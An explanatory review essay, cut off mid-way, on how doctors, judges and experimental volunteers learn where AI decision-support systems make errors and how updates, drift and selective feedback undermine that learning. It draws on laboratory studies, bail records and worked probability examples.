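# How Users of AI Decision Support Learn When It Fails, and What Updates Do to That Knowledge

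## Terms, settings and kinds of evidence

In an AI-advised decision, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Such decisions are common in hospitals and courts, where a nurse might receive an alert that a patient may be getting worse, or a judge might receive a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The person has to work out when to follow the advice, partly from experience of when it was wrong. That experience can go out of date when someone changes the system.

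*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts whether a patient will soon be back in hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and the doctor learns through use that it is dependable on elderly patients and stops second-guessing it there. A new version is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor goes on accepting its advice about them. A more accurate system can therefore lead to worse decisions. Whether it does depends partly on how many of its errors are new. Researchers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

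### The decision cycle

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), break an AI-advised decision into four steps that repeat with every case:

1. A case arrives.
2. The system, which may be mistaken, recommends an action.
3. The person looks at the case and the recommendation and decides.
4. The world returns a result, good or bad, which depends on the decision, on what the best decision would have been, and on costs such as the time spent.

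In the readmission example, a patient is ready to go home and the system predicts that they will return to hospital. The doctor decides whether to place the patient in an expensive special outpatient programme. Some weeks later, the patient has either been readmitted or not. The user learns in step four, which is also where real institutions differ most from the scheme, because results come late and the user learns the outcome only for some cases, depending on the decision taken. Researchers call this second problem selective feedback.

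Through this cycle, the user learns a mental model of the system's reliability, which is a set of beliefs about when the system is right or wrong. These beliefs are about the error boundary, the division between cases the system gets right and cases it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write both as functions. The error boundary *f* takes a case *x* and the system's recommendation *h(x)*, and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. The mental model *m* returns "true" if the user trusts the system on that case and "false" if not. Its input is *x′*, the features of the case that the user has access to, which may differ from the ones the system uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, which isn't in the health record, while the system may have the latest test results and trends. Two patients can therefore look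 alike to the doctor even though the system is right about one and wrong about the other.

The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates the patients a system labels high risk from those it labels low risk. Suppose a readmission predictor is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and always right about everyone else. This error boundary is simple enough for a doctor to learn without knowing how the predictor works, even if the decision boundary involves hundreds of variables.

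### "How does it work?" and "when does it err?"

The phrase "mental model" usually means something broader than this. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, used it for the internal picture people form of a device by using it. He had people think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on several kinds of pocket calculator. They pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing, because one crude rule that worked on every machine saved them from remembering which ones needed it. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people mix up similar devices, and that a model need not be technically accurate if it leads to a workable result. Two versions of one hospital tool are very similar devices, so a rule learned on the first will probably carry over to the second unless something prevents it.

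Later researchers split Norman's broad idea into functional models, which cover how to use a system, and structural models, which add how it works. Neither is the same as knowing when the system errs, and a recent experiment gives some reason to treat that knowledge separately. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant after watching a video that explained either how to use the assistant or both how to use it and how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who saw the fuller video scored better on questions about the system, but their finished letters contained more errors. In an exploratory analysis of the logs, they had also accepted more of the faulty suggestions, relative to the length of their letters.

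This evidence is weak. A pilot with eight people had pointed in the opposite direction, the fuller video was more than twice as long, and participants in both groups said they noticed the mistakes. Spotting a misspelling is also very different from spotting a wrong diagnosis. Still, the result gives some reason to question the assumption that explaining how a system works will teach people when to doubt it. From here on, "mental model" always means beliefs about when a system errs.

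### Trust, reliance and override

Trust is the user's attitude, or stated belief, that a system is dependable. Reliance is whether the user follows its advice. The distinction owes much to Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which was prompted by accidents such as that of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took it off course for 24 hours. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to use it. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

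An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance, the aim that Lee and See set for designers, requires avoiding both. Raees and Papangelis point out that counting agreement doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well on average without ever telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

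The readmission story shows that overreliance can rise while trust and reliance stay the same. After the update, the doctor trusts the system on elderly patients as much as before and follows its advice as often, so neither a survey of trust nor a count of overrides would show a change. Overreliance has gone up because some of the advice the doctor follows has become wrong.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do, and say it has high functional specificity when it differs between the machine's separate functions and modes. We can extend the second idea from functions to groups of patients. For example, a doctor could have roughly the right overall opinion of a 98% accurate system but be badly wrong about which patients it fails on.

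### What users meet in hospitals and courts

Predictive AI is now common in American hospitals. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) cites an American Hospital Association survey in which 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was forecasting how inpatients' health would develop, reported by 92% of the hospitals that used predictive AI.

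Deterioration and sepsis alerts belong to this group. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment is dangerous.) The software computes a risk score from vital signs, test results and other record entries, then either alerts staff when the score passes a threshold or ranks patients on a list. A nurse or doctor who doubts an alert can go to the bedside, repeat the measurements or order a test. Whether the patient gets worse usually becomes clear within hours or days, but treatment makes it harder to judge whether the alert was right. If a patient stays well after an alert, it may have been a false alarm or the treatment may have worked.

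Image readers mark or classify suspicious areas on a scan. The user has the same scan as the system and can look again or ask a colleague to. A biopsy or a later scan may confirm the result, but mainly for patients whom someone decided to investigate further.

The newest kind of advice comes from language models, which answer a clinician's question about a case in ordinary prose. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records in 2024, but this figure does not separate clinical advice from other uses. The definitions above fit language models poorly because an answer can be partly right, and a differently worded question about the same patient may get a different answer. This makes it harder to define the "case" on which a model is right or wrong.

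Courts use risk assessment tools, which score a person's chance of an outcome such as rearrest or a missed court date. Judges encounter these tools mainly when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and at sentencing. Many of the tools involve no machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record. A judge can check those facts against the file and redo the sum using the scoring sheet. The prediction is harder to check because the judge has no second test to run, the outcome takes months or years to arrive, and it may come before a different judge. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court.

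Bansal and colleagues treat doctors using a readmission predictor and judges using a reoffending predictor as making the same kind of decision. The decisions do have the same form, but doctors and judges get different feedback, which matters a great deal for learning, so a finding from hospital wards may not hold in courtrooms.

Risk scores also make errors harder to define in both settings. A 20% risk of rearrest is neither right nor wrong about one defendant, whether or not that defendant is rearrested. The term "error" applies only when someone turns the score into a recommendation, by setting a threshold for release or for an alert, or uses it to rank people.

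### Updates, silent updates and drift

An update is a deliberate change to a system by its developer or the hospital, such as retraining it, moving its thresholds, giving it new inputs or replacing it. An update can affect patients even when their own information has not changed. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) considers an emergency department that adds laboratory results to its risk model. A patient who has had no blood drawn has no new data, but can still move down the alert list if other patients' scores rise. Clinicians then see a change in the patient's relative risk with nothing to explain it.

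A silent update is one that users are not told about. Even when users are told, they may not understand how or why the update changed the system's behaviour, a problem Hatherley (2025) calls "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. He imagines a doctor who enters the same findings for two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Knowing that the second diagnosis came from the newer version does not settle which one to believe. A doctor who moves between two hospitals can face the same problem if each hospital retrains its copy of a system on local data.

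Drift is a change in a system's performance that happens because the cases or the data changed while the model did not. Hatherley gives several examples of how this can happen. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Richer patients may move into a poor district and bring a different mix of diseases, or a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more people to be tested for a rare condition. Drift and a silent update can look identical to a user, since in both cases a familiar tool starts to fail in unfamiliar places. However, whoever made the update could have announced it, whereas drift goes unnoticed until somebody measures performance. According to Healthcare Dive, 79% of American hospitals with predictive AI did some evaluation or monitoring after launch in 2024.

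The usual remedy for drift is to update the model, so a properly maintained model will keep changing. In what Hatherley calls continuous updating, new data feeds back into the model all the time, so there may be no single date on which users could be told to start learning its failures again.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, describes two flawed ways to infer one. Researchers can ask people, but this depends on introspection and may alter what they believe. For example, asking whether a system is trustworthy can make people more suspicious of it. Researchers can also watch what people do, but workload, stress and fatigue affect behaviour too.

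Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Much of what researchers know about overreliance therefore comes from people without the training or the responsibility of a doctor or a judge. The table lists the main kinds of evidence on how users learn a system's errors and what happens when those errors change.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
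|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Work out what a user could learn from a given stream of cases and outcomes | When learning is possible at all | How well real people learn |
| Laboratory experiments | Control a system's errors while volunteers work with it | Whether a change in errors or feedback causes a change in behaviour | Whether professionals with real stakes and long practice behave alike |
| Experiments on medical and legal cases | Present scans or case files with right and wrong advice | How often people follow wrong advice or reject right advice | What months of use on a busy ward or in court would teach them |
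| Interviews and surveys | Ask clinicians and judges about their tools | What users believe, and the reasons they give | Whether the beliefs are accurate or guide decisions |
| Records of deployed tools | Compare recommendations with actual decisions | How often users override in routine work | Why they did so and, where outcomes are missing, whether they were right |
| Simulations of retraining | Build an old and a new model from real data and compare their errors | How many new errors an update can bring, and for whom | Whether users would notice or adapt |

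## What a user would have to observe to learn where a system fails

For each kind of case, a user needs to know whether the system is right often enough to be worth following, but not exactly how often it is right. How often is enough depends on how much right advice helps them and wrong advice harms them.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a user gains *G* by accepting right advice, loses *L* by accepting wrong advice, and gets zero by setting the advice aside and deciding alone. If the system is right about this kind of case with probability *p*, accepting its advice pays *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than zero only when

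*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Bansal and colleagues paid players of an assembly-line game 4 cents for accepting right advice and took away 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. The threshold above which accepting advice gains money on average is therefore 16/20, or 80%. Advice that is right 95% of the time earns 3 cents a case on average, while advice that is right 60% of the time loses 4 cents. The threshold applies separately to each kind of case, so a system that is right 95% of the time overall may still not be worth following for some group of patients.

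The threshold also depends on what the system advises. If treating a patient who needs it gains 16 and treating one who doesn't loses 4, the threshold falls to 20%, and a clinician should act on alerts above it even if they are usually wrong. Someone who responds to many false alarms may therefore have an accurate mental model of the system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) derives a more general threshold of the same form, where *G* is how much better it is to act than not to act when the patient needs treatment, and *L* is how much better it is not to act when the patient doesn't.

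Setting the value of deciding alone at zero is a simplification, because doctors and judges also make mistakes. If their mistakes do as much harm as accepting wrong advice, and their right decisions do as much good as accepting right advice, the rule is simply to follow the person or the system, whichever is right more often on that kind of case. But the user then has to learn their own error rate as well as the system's.

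### What makes errors easy or hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues define two properties of an error boundary and one property of the task that should affect how easily people learn it.

An error boundary has high parsimony if a short description captures it. "Wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure" is one combination of two facts. "Wrong about older patients with high blood pressure, and about younger patients with low blood pressure" is two combinations of two facts each, so it is less parsimonious. A user who has learned only half of the longer description will not expect the errors described by the other half.

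Stochasticity is the degree to which even the best description of where the system fails is wrong. The boundary in the first example is non-stochastic if the system is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. It becomes more stochastic if the system is right about 10% of those young patients. A correct recommendation for one of them then no longer proves that the description is wrong. The system may also make errors on patients outside the description, which is probably worse for learning because the user may start looking for a pattern that includes those errors.

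The more features each case has, the more possible descriptions of the system's errors the user has to consider. Suppose that errors depend on some pair of yes-or-no features, and the user has just seen the first error. Three pairs could explain it if each case has three features, but 190 could if each case has 20. Later cases rule out some of these pairs, but much more slowly when the boundary is stochastic.

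Real case files have many features. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, studied 569,265 bail cases. They calculated that even if every recorded fact about the defendant, the charge and the criminal record were reduced to a yes or no, there would still be 134,062 distinct kinds of case, with an average of 4.24 cases in each. These cases were spread across 265 judges, so no single judge could learn a tool's reliability one kind of case at a time. Judges have to generalise from one kind of case to another, and they may rely on the wrong features when they do.

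Representation mismatch, in which the user and the system have different facts about a case, can make a non-stochastic boundary look stochastic. For example, a system might be wrong about every patient whose blood test is more than a day old. A doctor who sees the test result but not its date could not learn from experience which patients the system fails on.

A mismatch can also help the user when the user knows something the system doesn't. A doctor who knows that a patient has stopped taking their tablets can predict that a system without this information will underestimate the risk. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) similarly model bail decisions in which judges have private information that the algorithm lacks. Court records can help show whether judges use that information well.

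A system that reports its confidence may spare users some of this work, since they can learn how far to trust "90% sure" without describing the cases behind it. *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on AI confidence signals, found that over repeated trials people became better at judging when the AI was right, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But confidence scores add situations to learn about. Corvelo Benz and colleagues define a situation as a pairing of the user's own confidence with the system's, so four levels of one and ten of the other make 40 situations. They prove that, in the worst case, any learner's total loss from not yet knowing the best policy grows at least in proportion to the square root of the product of the number of situations and the number of cases. With four times as many situations, a learner therefore needs about four times as many cases to reach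 the same average loss per case.

They also show that learning is easier if the outcome never becomes less likely as the person's and the system's confidence rise. The user then only has to find one cut-off in the system's confidence for each level of their own confidence. This result assumes the system does not change, so we can't infer from it how quickly a user could relearn the cut-offs after an update.

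### A worked example of slow learning

Suppose a user handles 20 cases a week with a system that is right 95% of the time. That caseload is realistic for a busy judge, since the 25 busiest in Rambachan and Ludwig's data each heard at least 5,000 cases in five years, or about 19 a week. Suppose also that one subgroup makes up 5% of the cases, and that the system gets 20% of the cases in that subgroup wrong.

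The user sees one subgroup case a week on average, and so sees a subgroup error about once every five weeks. Over the same five weeks, they see about four errors on other cases, so the errors that would reveal the pattern are outnumbered by unrelated ones. After five subgroup cases, there is still about a one in three chance that the user has seen no subgroup error (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

After 20 weeks, the user has seen about 20 subgroup cases. Suppose the system was wrong on four and right on 16. A beta distribution is a standard way to represent how plausible each possible error rate now is. If the user began by treating every error rate as equally likely, the result is a Beta(5, 17) distribution, and its central 95% runs from about 8% to about 42%.

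With the payoffs from the game, the user should accept the advice if the error rate is below 20%. The interval includes both 10%, at which accepting earns 2 cents a case, and 35%, at which it loses 3 cents, so after almost five months the user still cannot tell whether to follow the advice. Getting an interval about half as wide, from roughly 13% to 30%, would take 80 subgroup cases, or about a year and a half.

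This calculation makes favorable assumptions: the user already suspects this subgroup, remembers every case in it and learns every outcome, and nobody updates the system during the year and a half.

### Outcomes that users never see

Users learn little about a system's reliability from experience if they don't find out which recommendations were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had volunteers discuss reasoning questions with language models that argued for either right or wrong answers. When volunteers learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so an assistant no longer gained any advantage from having been right before. The volunteers had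 only five conversations each, on questions chosen to be difficult, and a professional might detect bad advice in their own field without being told the correct answer.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) that courts provide feedback only on defendants whom judges release. The table applies this to a tool that recommends release or detention.

| Tool recommends | Judge decides | What the outcome can show about the advice |
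|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether the tool was too lenient |
| Detain | Release | Whether the tool was too harsh |
| Release | Detain | Nothing |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing |

A judge who always follows the tool can see when it was too lenient but not when it was too harsh. The only errors that come to light are releases of defendants who then missed court or were arrested again, so the judge may conclude that the tool is lenient even if it is too harsh just as often.

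Researchers have the same difficulty. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing a lending model on a company's past loans. The company had recorded whether borrowers repaid, so he could check the model when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made. He had no outcome to check when the model would have approved an applicant the officers had refused. Statisticians can put limits on the missing outcomes by comparing many decision-makers, but an individual judge can't do this while deciding cases.

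The outcomes that judges do learn about may also mislead them. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. That arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant, and the researchers detected no improvement in the judges' accuracy afterwards.

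In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova note that diagnosis has the same gap. A doctor who accepts a system's advice not to investigate a shadow on a scan may not find out for years, if ever, that it was a tumour.

Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct. Suppose a system that predicts patient deterioration issues 100 alerts, 50 of them correct, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those 50 patients. Ninety patients then stay well. A nurse who counts all 90 as false alarms will think the system is wrong 90% of the time, while a nurse who credits the treatment may think it is almost always right. The system is right 50% of the time, and the better the treatment works, the harder it is to judge the alerts from patients' outcomes.

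Some medical decisions give full feedback. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the example of a doctor who starts antibiotics immediately but also sends a sample to the laboratory to test whether the infection is resistant. The result arrives whichever drug the doctor chose, so learning should be much easier where such tests are routine.

### How a wrong belief can last

Enough feedback should eventually correct a mistaken belief about a system, but selective feedback may not, because the belief can stop the user from collecting the evidence against it. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains why only underestimates persist. Someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, whereas someone who underestimates it stops choosing it and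 never finds out.

We can see this with the payoffs from the game. Suppose that a system is right in 90% of cases in some group, so its advice is well worth following, and that users find out whether advice was right only when they accept it. Each user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen six cases, five right and one wrong, which puts reliability at 83%. If the first recommendation turns out wrong, the estimate falls to 5/7, or 71%. This is below the 80% threshold, so the user stops accepting the advice, gets no more feedback, and never revises the estimate. An error on the second or third case also takes the estimate below the threshold. At least 27% of users (1 − 0.9³) will therefore permanently reject good advice, even though they updated their beliefs correctly on the evidence they had.

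Users could occasionally accept advice they distrust to learn whether it is right. That is reasonable in a game, but judges would find it hard to justify releasing a defendant they believe to be dangerous in order to test a risk tool.

People can fall into such a trap without bad luck. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people played a beekeeper deciding whether to collect honey from a series of hives. The bees varied in four ways, such as having stripes or spots, and were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features. Collecting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, collecting from dangerous ones cost 10 cents, and avoiding the hive earned nothing. One group found out whether the bees in the hives they avoided were dangerous, and the other did not.

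In a final test, the group with full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the group with selective feedback. People with selective feedback were more likely to act as if one feature alone signalled danger, so they avoided many friendly bees as well. In a computer simulation of the same kind of task, Rich and Gureckis gave a learner equally little feedback but spread it at random over the cases. The bias disappeared, so the trap came from which outcomes were missing rather than how many.

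The experiment involved no AI advice, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the money they earned. But the rule that people missed, a combination of two features, is the kind of error boundary that a doctor or judge might have to learn. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports a later series of experiments in which people still fell into the trap when the researchers tried several ways of preventing it.

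Which false beliefs a user keeps probably depends on the setting. A judge who wrongly distrusts a tool's advice to release young defendants will detain them and see nothing to contradict that distrust. If the judge wrongly trusts the advice instead, some of the released defendants will miss court dates. The reverse is probably true of deterioration alerts. A nurse who wrongly ignores them will see patients get worse, but one who wrongly trusts them will see treated patients stay well, just as if the alerts had been right.

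### What this predicts

If this account is right, users should learn about rare errors slowly, and experienced colleagues should often disagree about them. Among users who have each seen 20 cases from the subgroup in the worked example, about 7% will have seen at most one error and about 9% will have seen seven or more. These two groups would form very different mental models of the same system, even if everyone in them reasoned well.

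Early impressions are likely to weigh heavily, partly because of the hot stove effect and partly because a simple average counts old cases as much as new ones. Suppose a doctor has seen 100 cases from one group, with five errors, when a silent update raises the error rate for that group to 40%. If the doctor averages over all the group's cases, their estimate will take another 75 cases to reach the 20% break-even point. At one case a week, that is almost a year and a half of following advice they should reject. People may learn even more slowly when nobody tells them the outcomes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment without explicit feedback, found no overall learning over time, and its participants responded to advice differently depending on whether it agreed with what they already thought.

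When users see outcomes only for advice they accept, updates that improve a system should also be harder to notice than updates that make it worse. A judge who has stopped following a tool's advice to release some group of defendants will see no evidence that a new version's advice about that group is excellent.

Finally, users will probably learn a system's overall accuracy well before they learn its error boundary. In the worked example, the user has seen 400 cases after 20 weeks, and the system got 20 of them wrong. The overall error rate is therefore between about 3% and 8%, but the rate for the subgroup could still be anywhere from 8% to 42%. If an experimenter asked this user how often the system is right, the user would probably give a good answer. The experimenter would have to ask about particular cases to discover how little the user knows about where the system fails.

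## Laboratory experiments on learning an AI system's errors

An ideal learner remembers every case and weighs each one correctly. To study how people actually learn an AI system's errors, researchers give volunteers an AI adviser and decide in advance which of its recommendations will be wrong.

### An assembly line with an adviser called Marvin

The payoffs of 4 and 16 cents used earlier come from a game called CAJA, which Bansal and colleagues ran in 2019. The player decides whether each object on an assembly line is defective. The objects differ in features such as color, shape and size. An AI adviser called Marvin gives a verdict on each object, and the player can accept it or press a "compute" button to get the correct answer. Accepting wins or loses money under those payoffs, while computing earns nothing. The player gets feedback after every choice.

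The software randomly selects which kinds of object are defective, and players cannot inspect objects for themselves, so they can earn a high score only by learning when Marvin is wrong. The game therefore isolates that skill, but it leaves out the medical or legal knowledge that professionals use to judge advice.

Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 people for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't really trying, leaving about 19 per version. This probably also removed some people who tried hard but learned badly, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

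Those who remained did learn on average. Over time, their earnings moved closer to those of a player who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong. The gap was largest in the early rounds and in rounds where Marvin made a mistake.

### How one player found the pattern

The paper describes one player's choices in detail. In her version of the game, the objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

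She first lost money by accepting Marvin's verdict on a small red circle, and soon began overriding its verdicts on such circles. However, she went on accepting its verdicts on small blue circles and lost money on several before she started overriding those too. Then she accepted a wrong verdict on a small red circle, the kind of object she had learned about first. After that, she began treating all small circles the same way and made no more mistakes. Most of her errors came before round 45, in roughly the first half of the game.

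Bansal and colleagues inferred her beliefs from her choices, so we can't be sure what she was thinking. Her late mistake on a red circle might have been a lapse of attention, but the sequence of her choices is consistent with learning two separate exceptions and later noticing what they had in common.

Her early belief was over-fitted, meaning it left out some of the cases Marvin got wrong. A belief can also be over-generalized, as hers would have been if she had distrusted Marvin on all small objects. A player loses 16 cents each time an over-fitted belief leads her to accept a wrong verdict, but gives up only 4 cents each time an over-generalized one leads her to reject a right verdict. A player who is unsure how far a pattern extends therefore has a good reason to distrust Marvin too widely.

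This player saw only three features, far fewer than a real case file contains, and still needed dozens of rounds to learn a rule about two of them.

### What made Marvin's errors harder to learn

Other versions of the game varied the pattern of errors. Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Bansal and colleagues found that team performance could differ even when the systems were equally accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't explain these differences.

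However, longer descriptions were not always harder to learn, so length is a poor guide to difficulty. With the number of visible features fixed, scores rose as the researchers added features to a single combination. They attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

The researchers also made the pattern less reliable by changing how often Marvin was wrong about objects that fitted the description and objects that did not. The table shows the four versions and the average payoff from accepting Marvin's advice, calculated from the rules of the game.

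| Errors on objects that fit | Errors on other objects | Payoff from accepting, objects that fit | Payoff from accepting, other objects | Correct choices over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed close to 50% |

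In the first three versions, the system made errors only on objects that fitted the description. People improved in all three, although unreliable patterns slowed them down. They barely improved in the fourth version, where the system could make errors on any object.

Part of the reason may be that players gained little by learning to trust Marvin in the fourth version. On objects outside the description, Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% break-even point. A player would need to see about 200 outcomes, probably more than the game contained, to be reasonably sure that the true figure was above 80%. Someone who saw a few early errors and pressed "compute" from then on gave up only a cent per object. The low reward doesn't explain why players accepted advice on objects that fitted the description, since that lost 13 cents on average.

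People learned least in the version of the game most like a real tool. This result matters most for hospitals and courts because real systems rarely confine their errors to one well-defined group.

The finding comes from a few dozen online workers in 2019, and it would be good to have much more evidence. But comparisons of this kind seem uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

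A larger recent experiment varied where the errors fell but did not measure whether people learned the pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly.

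The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on complex ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, because such failures are surprising and make a tool seem harder to predict.

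People clearly noticed how often the tool failed, but they seem to have responded weakly. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids dropped by only 6 cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability rather than the tool's. It is also unclear from the average bid whether people bid less for the diagrams the tool was bad at. Anthis and colleagues leave it to future work to test how much it matters whether an error pattern is easy to learn.

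### Beliefs that carry over from one task to another

Many AI systems now do several tasks, and may be much better at some than at others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested whether people form a separate opinion of an assistant for each task. They had 240 American adults work with one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, for 7,200 trials in all, and the researchers varied the order of the tasks.

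On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

Opinions about the assistant carried over between tasks. If one person finished a task with a belief 20 points higher than another's, that person typically started the next task with a belief about 6 points higher. Some of this could reflect personality, since people who were generally more willing to trust automation started each task with higher expectations. But task order was random, and the assistant's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's beliefs at the start of the next, which a general tendency to trust automation can't explain. This link disappeared once the analysis included people's beliefs at the end of the earlier task, as we would expect if experience affects later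 expectations by changing beliefs.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since someone who has never seen an assistant plan a trip could reasonably take its record on grammar as a weak clue to how well it will plan one. But the clue may be badly misleading, and ten trials may not be enough to correct the user's expectations. A doctor who finds that a language model writes excellent letters might similarly expect too much of its advice about drug doses.

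These beliefs were linked to whether people let the assistant answer. The odds were about 47% higher for people whose belief in the assistant was 20 points higher, among those equally confident in themselves, and about 27% lower for people with 20 points more confidence in themselves, among those with the same belief in the assistant.

The experiment tests what Lee and See call functional specificity. Participants adjusted to each task but kept part of their earlier opinion. The experiment can't be used to study how people learn which grammar questions or trips an assistant gets wrong, because the assistant's errors fell at random within each task.

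### Small changes of mind, or none at all

The same experiment measured how far people changed their beliefs after seeing the assistant succeed or fail. How far they should have changed them depended on how firmly they held their starting beliefs, so before each task the researchers asked each person what they would think after seeing one right answer and after seeing one wrong answer. From the replies, they estimated how many earlier cases would carry the same weight as the starting belief.

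The ideal change in belief after each new outcome is then

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

where *f* is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, *m* is the ideal learner's belief just before that outcome, *n* is the number of cases the starting belief is worth, and *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far, including the new one. Suppose someone starts at 60%, holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen eight cases, and then sees the assistant make a mistake. The ideal change is −0.6/9, or about 7 points, which takes the belief down to 53%. Participants on average moved about half as far as this formula implies, so a typical person would have ended up at about 57%.

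An average of one half could mean that everybody makes half-sized changes, or that people often make no change and sometimes make a full one. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) used the same data to test which was closer to the truth. After feedback, 67% of the reported beliefs did not change. Among those that did, the average change was about 95% of the ideal.

The 95% figure does not show that people are nearly ideal learners some of the time, because removing every case in which someone made no change is bound to raise the average. An unchanged report also doesn't prove that the person learned nothing. People may have tired of moving a slider after every trial, or rounded their answers and ignored small changes.

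But many of those who never moved the slider were wrong from the start. At the end of a task, their stated beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for people who changed their answer at least once during the experiment.

People were more likely to change their answer when the outcome was further from what they expected. If someone is 90% sure that a system will be right, the outcome differs from their expectation by 10 points when the system is right and by 90 when it is wrong. A trusting user should therefore revise their opinion mostly after errors. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (about 37% of the time) than in later ones (about 29% to 33%). Given both patterns, a long run of small surprises could do little to change a settled opinion, but ten trials per task are too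 few to show this directly.

### Noticing errors without being told the answer

CAJA players and the participants in the multi-task experiment got feedback after every decision. Doctors and judges, however, often have only the case to go on, and must decide whether advice is wrong by comparing it with their own judgment.

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants. For each applicant, they read a CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score and then gave their own. For three applicants, the algorithm's score matched the average rating from a group of graduate students in organizational psychology. For the other three, it was 40% too low. Nobody told the participants which scores were wrong.

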